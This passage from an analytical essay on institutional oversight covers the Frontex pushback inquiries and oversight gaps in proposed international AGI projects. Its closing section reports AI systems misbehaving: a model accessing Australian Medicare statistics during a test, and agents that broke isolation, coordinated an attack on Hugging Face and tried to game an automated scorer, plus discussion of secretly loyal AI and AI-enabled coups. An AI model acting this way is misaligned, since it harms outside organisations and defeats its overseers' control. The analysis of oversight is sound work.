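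Special advocates have still caught serious errors. In 2006, one working on two British cases noticed that the government had given the court contradictory accounts of the same forged passport. In 2009, the European Court ruled that people must know enough of the allegations against them to give their advocates useful instructions. British judges applied this ruling to restrictions on terrorism suspects, and the government lifted some of them rather than disclose more. The UN's sanctions Ombudsperson has no special advocates, who could question secret evidence on a petitioner's behalf.

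The monitor the Commission appoints at the US Treasury is the closest international equivalent to a cleared inspector with real power. The monitor can review searches of European bank data as they happen, ask for a better justification and block a search. According to official reviews of the agreement, the monitors have queried many searches and stopped a few, mostly because the search terms were too broad. The monitor can see material that O'Reilly could not, but the United States must approve and clear the appointee, and individual searches remain secret.

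International judges have also overcome originator control by refusing to proceed without the documents. In 2008 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court held about 200 documents that might have helped Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of using child soldiers. Most came from the UN, which had supplied them in confidence and would not let the defence or even the judges see them. The judges halted the trial in June and ordered Lubanga's release, though he stayed in custody during an appeal. The UN then agreed to let the judges read the documents, and the trial could go ahead. The judges had leverage because the UN wanted Lubanga tried, whereas O'Reilly's decision to close her inquiry did not stop the flow of bank data to the United States.

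## How overlapping EU overseers exposed Frontex's part in border pushbacks

Frontex, the EU's border agency, keeps many of its border observations secret, but several outside bodies have the right to investigate its work. Between 2020 and 2022, they established that Frontex managers had failed to act on evidence of illegal returns from Greece to Turkey and had withheld some of that evidence from the agency's own rights officer. The director resigned, but no court is known to have ordered Frontex to compensate anyone.

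### Pushbacks and joint operations

In a pushback, border guards force people back across a border or out to sea without considering whether they need protection. EU legislation does not define the term. A pushback is illegal if it breaks either of two rules. The first, non-refoulement, forbids returning people to a place where they risk persecution, torture or similar treatment. The second requires ships to help people in danger at sea.

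If a patrol boat stops a dinghy near the Greek island of Samos, removes its engine and tows it back into Turkish waters, the crew has probably breached both duties. Nobody has asked the passengers whether they need asylum, and an overcrowded dinghy without an engine may sink. EU rules on sea patrols do let guards order a boat to change course, but only if they respect both duties.

Courts still disagree with human rights groups about how far non-refoulement goes. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on the cases of people whom Poland, Latvia and Lithuania sent back to Belarus in 2021 and 2022, according to ERR's *Euroopa Inimõiguste Kohus andis loa migrante Valgevenesse tagasi saata*. It found violations only where the applicants were visibly vulnerable or had a specific reason to fear mistreatment. Amnesty International called the ruling a devastating blow to the ban on torture.

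Frontex mostly works through joint operations. A host country such as Greece commands the operation, while Frontex helps pay for it and provides officers, boats and aircraft, many of them lent by other European countries. Frontex's annual budget grew from €6 million in 2005 to more than €1.1 billion in 2025, and the agency is due to have a corps of 10,000 officers by 2027.

Frontex can say that the host country is responsible for any pushback because the host is in command. But Frontex can observe Greek crews from its aircraft, and everyone in a joint operation must report serious incidents to the agency. Article 46 of the Frontex regulation also requires the director to suspend or stop funding an operation if he or she considers that it involves serious or persistent rights violations.

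### A rights officer without the files

Since 2011 EU law has required Frontex's management board to appoint a Fundamental Rights Officer. The officer monitors whether the agency respects people's rights, advises the director and is entitled to all relevant information. Under the procedure in force from 2014 to 2021, staff had to label every possible rights violation "Category 4" and assign it to the officer.

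The first officer had been away for much of the previous two years when she left again in February 2020. Her deputy stood in until September, when the board appointed an interim officer who had been an adviser in the director's office.

Pressure at the Greek border rose sharply after Turkey announced at the end of February 2020 that it would no longer stop migrants from leaving for Europe. Frontex sent Greece reinforcements. The UN's refugee agency recorded almost 540 alleged informal returns from Greece between January 2020 and June 2022, according to The Conversation's *EU border agency Frontex accused of covering up human rights violations*. Greece has consistently denied carrying out pushbacks.

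On the night of 18 April 2020, the crew of a Frontex plane watched Greek coast guards put migrants back into a rubber boat, tow it towards Turkey and leave it adrift without an engine. Frontex filed the incident under a category of report that its rights officer did not receive, so she had no way of knowing that she should ask for the information, although she had a legal right to it.

### A letter, a news story and three inquiries

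On 8 October 2020, OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, received a letter alleging that pushbacks had been witnessed from Frontex aircraft, that Frontex managers had told staff to avoid the normal reporting line, and that senior officials bullied their subordinates. OLAF blacked out the sender's name in its final report.

Two weeks later Bellingcat, Lighthouse Reports, Der Spiegel and other media published a joint investigation. They had no right to see Frontex's files, so they compared videos and witness accounts with the public tracking signals of ships and aircraft. The comparison placed Frontex units at or near six apparent pushbacks. The reporters could show that a Frontex vessel had been close enough to see something, but they usually couldn't show what its crew had reported or what managers had done about it.

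The European Parliament's civil liberties committee wrote to Frontex with questions on 4 November, and OLAF opened its investigation a week later. On 1 December the director, Fabrice Leggeri, told the committee he had no evidence to support the allegations. Between 8 and 11 December OLAF searched offices at the agency's Warsaw headquarters and copied digital data.

Three other inquiries reported before OLAF did:

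- **The management board**, made up mainly of the heads of national border authorities, set up a working group to examine 13 incidents. In March 2021 the group cleared Frontex and its partners in eight of them but said it could not fully resolve the other five, or one more that it had added.
- **The European Ombudsman** examined how Frontex handled complaints and what its rights officer did. In June 2021 she criticised delays in carrying out the 2019 regulation, but closed the case because Frontex was resolving the situation.
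- **The European Parliament** set up a scrutiny group in February 2021, which reported on 14 July. The group found no conclusive evidence that Frontex itself had carried out pushbacks. But the agency had evidence of violations by countries it worked with, and it failed both to prevent them and to reduce the risk of more, according to Statewatch's *Full text of the European Parliament scrutiny group report* (2021).

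The board had the most direct authority over Leggeri but was badly placed to investigate, because Greece has a seat on it and its working group relied on information from Frontex and the Greek authorities. OLAF later found that a manager had given the group incorrect information about the rights officer's role in one case, though it did not establish that this was deliberate.

The Ombudsman had stronger rights of access, but she was examining whether a complaints procedure worked, and the most serious problem lay in incidents that Frontex had not reported properly. Parliament's scrutiny group asked better questions and came closest to the truth, and it also blamed the board for doing too little. But the group could not search offices or phones, so it had to infer what managers knew from the documents and answers they gave.

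Jonas Grimheden became Frontex's Fundamental Rights Officer in June 2021. That November he told EUobserver that he had suggested safeguards to the agency's management, which had not yet introduced them.

### What OLAF found

OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, can enter the premises of any EU body without warning, inspect its files and copy the contents of its devices. It needs no consent from the agency or the people under investigation. Karapatakis and Vavoula, in *Safeguarding of Fundamental Rights through Financial Scrutiny*, explain that its mandate also covers serious professional misconduct by EU staff, even without a loss to the budget. This allowed OLAF to investigate the treatment of migrants in the Frontex case, where it recorded no financial damage.

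The investigators interviewed 20 witnesses, sent questionnaires to ten more and analysed a large amount of digital data. They concluded that the allegations against the managers they had investigated were "proven". According to OLAF, the managers had between them done the following:

- They broke the rules on incident reports, so that the rights officer was excluded from some cases and staff never opened reports on others.
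- They severely limited the officer's access to information, including a surveillance system that Frontex shares with national border authorities.
- They moved a surveillance aircraft away from the Aegean Sea. One reason appears to have been to avoid witnessing possible rights violations there.
- They failed to act on signs that vessels Frontex helped to pay for had taken part in some of the incidents.
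- They took no appropriate action after hearing, on three occasions, that officers working in host countries might be keeping quiet for fear of the local authorities.
- They gave the European Commission and Parliament an incorrect or biased account of how Frontex had dealt with rights issues.

Frontex said it moved the aircraft because it needed planes elsewhere. But according to The Globe Post, investigators found a handwritten note saying that management had withdrawn the aircraft to avoid becoming a witness. The note dates from November 2020, months after the move, so on its own it proves only what its writer believed. It is more credible because the same managers were also keeping incidents from the rights officer.

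One manager tried to influence the choice of the next rights officer. OLAF found that he wanted to advertise the post before a new European commissioner took office, because he expected the commissioner to be too supportive of fundamental rights. Staff published the vacancy without first involving the management board, which was responsible for the appointment.

OLAF's report established misconduct by individual managers. OLAF could not inspect the Greek coast guard's files the way it could inspect Frontex's, and it did not rule on whether each return was illegal. Its evidence of concealment inside Frontex is therefore much stronger than its evidence of what happened at sea.

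### Leggeri's resignation and his defence

OLAF, which could only recommend action, finished its report on 15 February 2022 and recommended disciplinary proceedings. Leggeri and his former head of cabinet resigned on 28 April. The board then decided not to pursue proceedings against him, reasoning that the result could no longer affect his position.

Leggeri denied wrongdoing. In his resignation letter he argued that Frontex's mandate had quietly changed since the board renewed his appointment in 2019. He has since presented himself as a defender of Europe's borders against people who wanted the agency to concentrate on monitoring rights. The two tasks were in tension, and governments that wanted fewer arrivals were unlikely to complain that Frontex was too strict. But the rights officer's post dated from 2011, and the 2019 regulation that strengthened it was in force before the 2020 incidents.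 Leggeri therefore already had a duty to keep the officer informed when they occurred.

Fabrice Leggeri, Frontex's former director, became a member of the European Parliament in 2024 for France's far-right National Rally and joined the civil liberties committee that had once questioned him. That year the French Human Rights League and the aid group Utopia 56 filed a criminal complaint accusing him of complicity in crimes against humanity and torture. They alleged that he had encouraged his staff to help Greek and Libyan forces intercept migrants.

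The French anti-terrorism prosecutor's office, which handles such crimes, rejected the complaint, partly because it did not think the alleged Greek pushbacks amounted to crimes against humanity or torture. An investigating judge also rejected it. In March 2026 the Paris appeal court held that examining the complaint in the abstract could not settle the question, according to AFP's *Complicité de crimes contre l'humanité*. An investigation opened that May. Leggeri's lawyers told the French press that this was a "mechanical" result of the ruling, Doğansoy (2026) reported in *Complicité de crimes contre l’humanité*. Leggeri has not been convicted of anything.

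### The refused discharge

On 4 May 2022 Parliament postponed its decision on discharge for Frontex's 2020 budget because members had not seen the OLAF report. Parliament received an anonymised version in July, which only members of two committees could read. Frontex's acting director and its rights officer were still waiting for access to the report that autumn, although they were supposed to correct the failings it described.

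The European Parliament's *Second report on discharge in respect of the implementation of the budget* (2022) gives the budgetary control committee's reasons for refusing discharge. The committee was dismayed by the scale of the misconduct and the lack of accountability. Frontex had also not evaluated its work in Greece and employed only 31 of the 40 rights monitors it should have had by December 2020. Staff had reported 17 cases of alleged sexual harassment in 2020, and the agency had closed 15 of them without further action.

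The committee acknowledged that the acting director had improved the management culture and met most of Parliament's earlier conditions. But it doubted the board's view that only individuals had failed, since Frontex's checks and balances had let the misconduct continue for too long.

The report became public on 13 October, when the German transparency group FragDenStaat published it with Der Spiegel and Lighthouse Reports. FragDenStaat's *Systematic Cover-Up by EU Border Police Revealed* (2022) notes that the EU never meant to release the report. Five days later Parliament refused discharge by 345 votes to 284.

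Leggeri had already left, so the refusal mattered mainly as a warning to his successors. The postponement in May probably had more practical effect, because it gave members a reason to insist on seeing the OLAF report before they voted.

### Two judgments on compensation

None of these inquiries could award compensation to the people who had been sent back. They had to seek it by suing Frontex in the EU's General Court, which dismissed two important cases in 2023. On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice largely overturned the first decision and set aside the second.

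The first case, *WS and Others*, concerned a deportation flight. A Syrian Kurdish couple and their four children landed on the Greek island of Milos in October 2016 and said they wanted asylum. Within days, Greece and Frontex flew them to Turkey. They feared that Turkey would send them on to Syria, so they fled to Iraq.

The General Court held that Frontex could not have caused the harm, because only Greece could decide on asylum claims and returns. The Court of Justice found two errors in this reasoning, according to the CJEU's *Joint return operations* (2025), its press release on the case:

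1. Frontex has to do more than provide technical support. It must check that there is an enforceable written return decision for every person whom a country wants to put on a joint flight.
2. If anyone violates the passengers' rights during the flight, Frontex may be liable as well as the host country.

The first duty should stop Frontex from helping to remove people for whom there is no written decision. But the Court required the agency only to verify that a decision exists, not to judge whether it is right. Frontex could therefore still help a government remove people on the basis of carelessly issued decisions.

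The second case concerned Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian who says he landed on Samos in April 2020 to seek asylum and that the Greek authorities forced him back to sea. Frontex was running two operations at the time, according to the CJEU's *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025). The General Court dismissed his claim because he had not conclusively proved that he was present at the pushback.

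The Court of Justice held that such a demand would make the right to a remedy illusory. People adrift in a dinghy can rarely document what is happening to them, while Frontex collects surveillance data and is likely to hold relevant evidence. According to eucrim, a claimant must now provide prima facie evidence, meaning a sufficiently detailed, specific and consistent account that the pushback happened and that they were there. If they do, the General Court must investigate, which can include examining Frontex's records.

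One of the judges said Hamoudi's evidence met this standard, according to European Interest's *EU’s top court sides with a Syrian refugee’s appeal against Frontex*. The Court of Justice sent both cases back to the General Court, which must still decide whether Frontex broke its obligations and whether that caused the harm.

The new standard may help other claimants too. A related case, *FM v Frontex*, was still awaiting judgment in February 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Frontex Under Scrutiny* (2026). Völkerrechtsblog's *Restoring the Equality of Arms in Pushback Litigation* (2026) noted that in March 2026 Frontex had not yet been held liable for any involvement in pushbacks. The General Court does not appear to have decided either of the returned cases since then, and the Syrian family has been waiting for ten years.

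### What changed at Frontex

After the report leaked, Frontex described it as a "snapshot" of events in 2020 and pointed to reforms, some of which are real. In January 2022, before Leggeri left, the agency adopted a detailed procedure for deciding when to suspend an operation under Article 46. That July, the board set rules to ensure management acts on the rights officer's recommendations. The agency also raised its target for rights monitors from 40 to 46.

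The rights officer is therefore harder to ignore than in 2020, but the director still decides whether to suspend an operation. He did not use Article 46 in 2025, according to World Border Security Congress' *Frontex Consultative Forum publishes its 13th annual report*. That does not prove he was wrong in any particular case. Frontex can argue, as it did about Hungary, that staying lets it watch what the host country does. This argument is convincing only if its officers report what they see and managers act on the reports, a process that failed in Greece.

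Frontex also still depends on host countries. In June 2023 a fishing boat called the Adriana sank off Greece with hundreds of people on board. Rescuers recovered 82 bodies, and many more people were missing. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry and found in February 2024 that Frontex had offered Greece help from the air four times and got no answer. Under the rules, Frontex could not join the rescue without Greek consent. This inquiry went further than the one she had closed in 2021, because she questioned whether Frontex could meet its obligations at all while bound by such rules.

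In January 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor reprimanded Frontex for systematically passing information from interviews with migrants to Europol without checking whether Europol needed it. The reprimand came more than two years after an audit in October 2022.

The overseers have had the least effect on returns to Libya. European aircraft find boats and Libyan forces take the passengers back, a practice known as a pullback. Fayol and Harari (2026), in *Refoulement des migrants vers la Libye*, calculated that Frontex had left the "rescue" of more than 23,500 people to Libyan coast guards and militias between 2019 and 2024, despite many reports of torture and extortion in the country's detention centres. They relied partly on internal documents from Irini, an EU naval operation.

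The judgments of December 2025 may do little for these people. Carlier and Frasca (2026), in *Time to ring the Bell*, contrast them with a European Court of Human Rights decision that a case against Italy over a sea rescue involving Libya was inadmissible. They warn that protection against pushbacks is improving while protection against pullbacks lags behind. If so, European authorities have a legal incentive to leave returns to others.

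### Why the concealment failed

| | Fundamental Rights Officer | OLAF | Parliament's scrutiny group | EU courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it? | Staff reports, outside complaints or the officer | Anyone can send information; its head decides whether to investigate | The civil liberties committee | People who claim that Frontex harmed them |
| What information can it obtain? | All rights-related information on paper, much less in 2020 | Files, premises and devices, without consent | Documents and answers from officials | Evidence from the parties, or that the judges order |
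| What can it impose? | Advice | Recommendations | Nothing itself, though Parliament can refuse discharge | Compensation |
| How long does it take? | No fixed time | 16 months from the letter to the report | Under five months | Over four years so far in both cases |
| Who can overrule or abolish it? | The director can reject the advice; EU legislators can change the post | Agencies can decline to follow it; EU legislators can change its powers | Parliament | Only EU states, by changing the treaties |

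OLAF's search powers were probably the most important of these. Leggeri stayed in office through 18 months of news reports, the board's inquiry and the scrutiny group's findings, then resigned ten weeks after OLAF finished. Other pressures were growing. Parliament was about to vote on discharge, and that April Lighthouse Reports linked Frontex to pushbacks of at least 957 people. But OLAF had internal Frontex messages and notes, which were much harder to explain away than a ship's position on a map.

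OLAF also needed a reason to search, and it got one because some of the evidence was beyond Frontex's control. Migrants had phones, ships broadcast their positions, and people who knew about the agency's internal affairs could write to outside investigators. Turkey sent OLAF and Frontex digital material about alleged Greek pushbacks. Its quarrels with Greece gave it a motive to collect this material and gave investigators a reason to check it carefully. By contrast, Europol's unlawful data store left nothing that a journalist could have photographed.

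Because Frontex had several overseers, one weak inquiry did not end the scrutiny. The board cleared most of the incidents it examined and the Ombudsman closed her case, but OLAF was already working from different evidence. OLAF did not need permission from either, and Frontex's director could not appoint, pay or dismiss its investigators. If all the overseers had relied on Frontex's incident reports, having several would have helped much less.

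When overseers overlap, each can assume that another is dealing with the problem. Overlap also did not guarantee publicity. The full OLAF report reached the public only through a leak, and until then migrants who might have used it in court could not.

All these overseers were also bound by the limits of EU authority. They could question Frontex's managers, read their messages and refuse to approve their accounts, but they had no comparable power over the Greek crews accused of towing the boats.

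## What oversight the proposals for a joint AI project provide

OLAF could search Frontex's headquarters without the agency's consent. Most proposals for a joint AI project give nobody outside the project a comparable power. Their safeguards mainly protect member states from one another, especially from the United States, which would lead the project under the more detailed proposals.

### Who would decide in "Intelsat for AGI"

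Forethought's January 2026 note contains the most concrete plan. It is named "Intelsat for AGI" after the organization that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI and would agree not to train the most powerful models outside the project without its permission. Other countries, including China, could join later.

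Voting power would depend on share of equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that respect the limits on training outside the project. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block one, however small their shares. The draft treaty attached to the note counts these as major decisions:

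- which company builds the AI, and whether a private company may own and sell the results;
- the limits on what values and loyalties developers may give the AI;
- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it;
- whether to turn away a would-be member, and which non-members are in good standing;
- amending the treaty and enforcing it.

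A safety policy for AI development would also need two thirds of the votes. Everything else would apparently be up to the United States, including the budget, the timing of training runs, the choice of managers and how much the other members are told. It could change the amount of computing power above which members need permission to train their own models. The draft doesn't make clear whether "deploy" covers use inside the project, where a model might help build its successor, or who decides whether a question is major.

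Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) deliberately divides power this way, arguing that "letting the US call the shots day to day" makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic. A stricter treaty that the United States refused to sign would give its allies no say.

But the draft treaty is weaker than the note. It leaves out the second condition, the consent of two thirds of the founders, and it gives companies no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. That would be enough to make even major decisions alone, which the second condition would have prevented. This result is probably due to a drafting slip, since the note elsewhere gives the United States 52 percent of the votes.

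The other members could never outvote the United States, because together they would have at most 48 percent of the vote. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so they could not enforce it against the United States without its vote.

### Kill switches and split weights

If the United States broke the agreement, the other founders would have to rely on technical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The draft treaty includes the division of computing power but not the kill switches or the split weights.

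The note also doesn't explain whether one leader could use a kill switch alone. If so, one small country could stop the project over an unrelated quarrel. If all the leaders had to agree, the United States could prevent a shutdown. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a way around this problem. Several foreign countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the US data centres, which run only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could halt the data centres by withholding their messages, but five could not.

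Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than one already running in a US data centre, because the project has to decrypt a model to run it. Founders also need to know when to use either safeguard, but the note gives them no right to inspect the project's work. Japan might hold a working switch and still not know that the Americans were secretly using a model against the rules.

The draft treaty includes no complaint panel, ombudsman, parliamentary assembly, tribunal or auditor. The only expert body it mentions is a committee that might decide when the project has achieved AGI.

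The note's author describes the plan as unfinished and almost certainly wrong in its specifics, and he does not currently plan to develop it further. He worries that an international project would make worse decisions than well-regulated private companies and might concentrate power more. He concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people. But he expects participating countries to demand checks and balances, so negotiators might add some of the oversight bodies the plan lacks.

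### What oversight the original Intelsat had

Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements that favoured the United States even more. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percent from other members, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the United States could then pass these decisions without European votes.

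A committee of its members governed Intelsat, and an American company, COMSAT, managed it. In practice, the committee took most decisions unanimously. COMSAT also represented the United States on the committee, so it helped supervise itself. But members had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, a right that the 2026 draft treaty does not list among the benefits of membership.

Intelsat's most effective check was the promise to renegotiate. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40 percent and ended COMSAT's management of the system after a transition that ran until 1979. Each member country had one vote in an Assembly of Parties, though the assembly's members represented governments, not parliaments. Legal disputes between member governments and Intelsat could go to arbitration. Competition from other satellites and later from fibre-optic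 cables put further pressure on Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

"Intelsat for AGI" would also be an interim arrangement, lasting until five years after the arrival of AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. In the 1960s all sides expected the US lead to shrink, which made a later renegotiation valuable to the Europeans. Forethought acknowledges that US dominance in AI might grow instead. American developers currently depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for their chips, which gives the Netherlands and Taiwan leverage, but that leverage may disappear once the developers own enough chips.

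### An expert board that could stop training

The most thorough design for oversight concerns a project with only one member. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government brought AGI development under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should. Her proposals would work as follows:

1. **A board with binding authority.** Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts and give it the same access to data centres, information and people as contractors on site. One model for appointing it is the US board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. The nuclear board can only recommend, whereas the AI board could forbid.
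2. **Checkpoints.** Developers would need a supermajority of the board before they trained a large model, moved to the next stage of training, used the model internally or gave it new permissions. Each time, they would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe.
3. **Pauses from below.** Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. They might have to justify this to the internal auditors and risk monitors within an hour, and more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. The board would have the last word. The president could also order a halt.
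4. **A dissent channel.** Three reviewers, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would try to resolve a safety concern. A representative could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous, and the employee could appeal.
5. **Internal audit.** A specialised team, perhaps under its own inspector general, would test whether the safety measures worked. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

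Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that letting junior staff stop a training run invites sabotage. She thinks early approval by senior staff would limit the damage, and suggests a quick review of pause requests as an alternative. She also accepts that nobody can yet produce convincing safety evidence for models far more advanced than today's. Long pauses would be likely if the board applied its standard strictly.

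An international project could copy much of this design, but it would lack the institutions that support it in the United States. Congress can create the board, protect whistleblowers by law and call an inspector general to testify. A treaty would have to provide for all three. If member states elected the board by weighted vote, the United States could choose its members. Board members would also depend on their own governments for security clearances.

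Even in the United States, secrecy could defeat these arrangements. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would judge only whether a model was technically safe. She leaves its strategic uses to other officials and the dangers of concentrated power to other researchers. A model could therefore pass every checkpoint and still help its owner dominate other countries.

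### Investors, courts and the host government

Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies with shareholders around the world. Foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country, and vote at shareholder meetings. The host government, probably the United States, would be the main overseer and could block dangerous products or stop development. It might also place officials inside the company or set up an oversight board, which Bostrom thinks could react faster than ordinary regulation.

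A company has an advantage over an international organization in oversight because it has no immunity from lawsuits. If it were a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a social purpose, foreign governments could sue it in US courts for neglecting that purpose. A stock market listing would also require it to publish information and follow whistleblower rules. But Bostrom lists these requirements among the reasons AI companies have stayed private. He suggests remedies including regulatory exemptions and a listing somewhere like the Cayman Islands, which would weaken these protections.

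Shareholders also judge a company partly as owners, so they may want it to take a profitable risk that falls on other people. Poor countries could afford few shares. Bostrom replies that a purely American project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population, so even unequal ownership would spread influence more widely. The comparison with nationalisation is fair, but owning a few shares protects a person much less than being able to lodge a complaint that someone must investigate.

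### One project for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a secure institution that alone could develop advanced AI. Member states would ban large training runs everywhere else and verify one another's enforcement. *Taking control* (2023) says MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight", but the design by Hausenloy and colleagues has no parliament, court or complaint body to provide it. They mention an outside auditor, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, only as a possible addition. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments and face prison for revealing classified information, which would make whistleblowing very risky without a protected channel.

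Two other plans emphasize oversight more. *A Narrow Path* would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years and set up a stable international oversight system before moving on to transformative AI. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a joint laboratory for very risky AI, along with a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency and a mechanism for settling disputes. Separating the monitors from the laboratory is sound, but if only states could bring disputes, the mechanism would do little for a researcher or a harmed citizen.

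The project need not have a majority owner. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could pool their computing power and build competitive models together. In such a group, the other members might be able to outvote any single member.

### Checks by members and checks by outsiders

The table compares the four most detailed designs with the kinds of overseer that existing organizations have.

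| | Forethought | Hastings-Woodhouse | Bostrom | Hausenloy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | Votes, kill switches, split weights | Only one state | Shareholder votes, possible kill switches | Verify one another's ban on outside training |
| Auditors or investigators | None | Internal audit, perhaps an inspector general | Internal oversight, possible oversight board | Possible outside auditor |
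| Ombudsman or staff channel | None | Dissent channel, whistleblower protection | Whistleblower rules if listed | None |
| Court or tribunal | None | No new one | Host country's courts | None |
| Parliament | None | Congress | Host country's legislature | None |
| Complaint panel for outsiders | None | None | None | None |

Votes, kill switches and split model weights would let members restrain one another. Germany, for example, could use them to restrain the United States. But no one could use them to restrain all nine founders acting together, and the members might well agree on a policy that harmed everyone else, just as the World Bank's shareholders and India agreed on the Narmada dam.

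Suppose Brazil believed that the project had used its AI to break into Brazilian government networks. Under the Forethought plan, the project would have promised not to violate Brazil's sovereignty, but Brazil would have no body to complain to. Brazil would get about 0.2 percent of the equity for free, but a seat on the project's board requires more than 1 percent of the investment. If Brazil protested strongly, the members could vote on whether it was still in good standing.

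The strongest checks in these plans would work like this:

| | Founders in "Intelsat for AGI" | Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Bostrom's host government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it? | Founding members | Scheduled checkpoints, or staff who halt a run | Its own officials |
| What information can it obtain? | Unspecified | The same as on-site contractors | What the law requires, or what embedded officials see |
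| What can it impose? | A blocked major decision or a shutdown | A ban on training or internal use | A ban on products or development |
| How long does it take? | Unspecified | Hours in an emergency; otherwise unspecified | Possibly too long, if it relies on new regulations |
| Who can overrule or abolish it? | Members, by amending the treaty with US consent | Congress | Its legislature and courts |

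Whether any of these checks would work against very capable AI is a separate problem. Even against human misconduct, withholding money would give members little leverage if the project, like WIPO, could cover its costs from its own income.

The companies that built the AI for "Intelsat for AGI" would still face some outside oversight because they would remain subject to national law. Their employees could use national courts, and legislators could question their executives. But if the companies were American, most of this oversight would come from American courts and legislators.

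A short draft treaty cannot include everything, and existing organizations also gained many of their overseers late. The World Bank was almost 50 years old when it created the Inspection Panel, and the UN was 49 when it created its Office of Internal Oversight Services. But "Intelsat for AGI" might have only a few years before its AI became decisive. After that, adding an overseer to its treaty would still require the United States' vote.

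## Whether human overseers could check an organization with superhuman AI

A check on an organization has five steps. Someone notices a problem, an overseer gets access to the evidence, the overseer understands it, someone acts in time, and the organization or its leaders face consequences. At Frontex, reporters and a letter-writer raised the alarm, OLAF searched the agency's offices, its investigators understood the managers' messages, and the director resigned as Parliament's vote on discharge approached. If any step had failed, he might well have stayed.

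A joint AI project might use superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at most intellectual work, to run its own affairs. Nobody has yet had to oversee such an organization. The closest evidence comes from AI companies, where several serious incidents in 2026 tested some of the same oversight steps. A project with legal immunity would probably be harder to check than these companies, which people can sue and governments can regulate.

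### Noticing

UN inspectors found that whistleblowing uncovers more fraud and corruption than all other methods combined. Whistleblowing works because misconduct usually requires the help, or at least the silence, of people who might object. An organization that used AI to keep its accounts, write its software and draft its board papers would employ fewer such people.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers the extreme case of a small group using AI to seize a country. Strikes and civil disobedience might fail because AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new rulers could replace even their own supporters. Replacing staff with AI would also leave fewer witnesses to lesser misconduct. Europol's data protection officer could warn his superiors about an unlawful data store only because the agency employed a person to check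 for such things.

AI could also report misconduct. Davidson suggested on a Future of Life Institute podcast that developers build AI systems to follow the law and their organization's rules, and to report suspicious activity to several powerful people. An AI accountant could read every invoice and would have no career to lose by reporting what it found. But the people training it could make it secretly loyal to one person or group, as Forethought describes, and outsiders would find that loyalty hard to detect. Members could rely on an AI whistleblower only if they could check how the project had built it.

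People outside the organization may not notice that it has harmed them. On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach, when it emailed a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company says the model was looking for answers during a test and accessed no personal health records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes further delays in Canberra after the email arrived.

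Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach was not very sophisticated. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia, a rich country, therefore depended on the developer to report its own breach, and a more capable AI would presumably leave fewer traces.

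OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its records after a worse incident. By October it had told more than 100 organizations about intrusions or similar problems involving its AI. It was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the search would cost as much in less than five months as the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) did in all of 2025.

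### Getting access

The worse incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) on a set of hacking problems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat.

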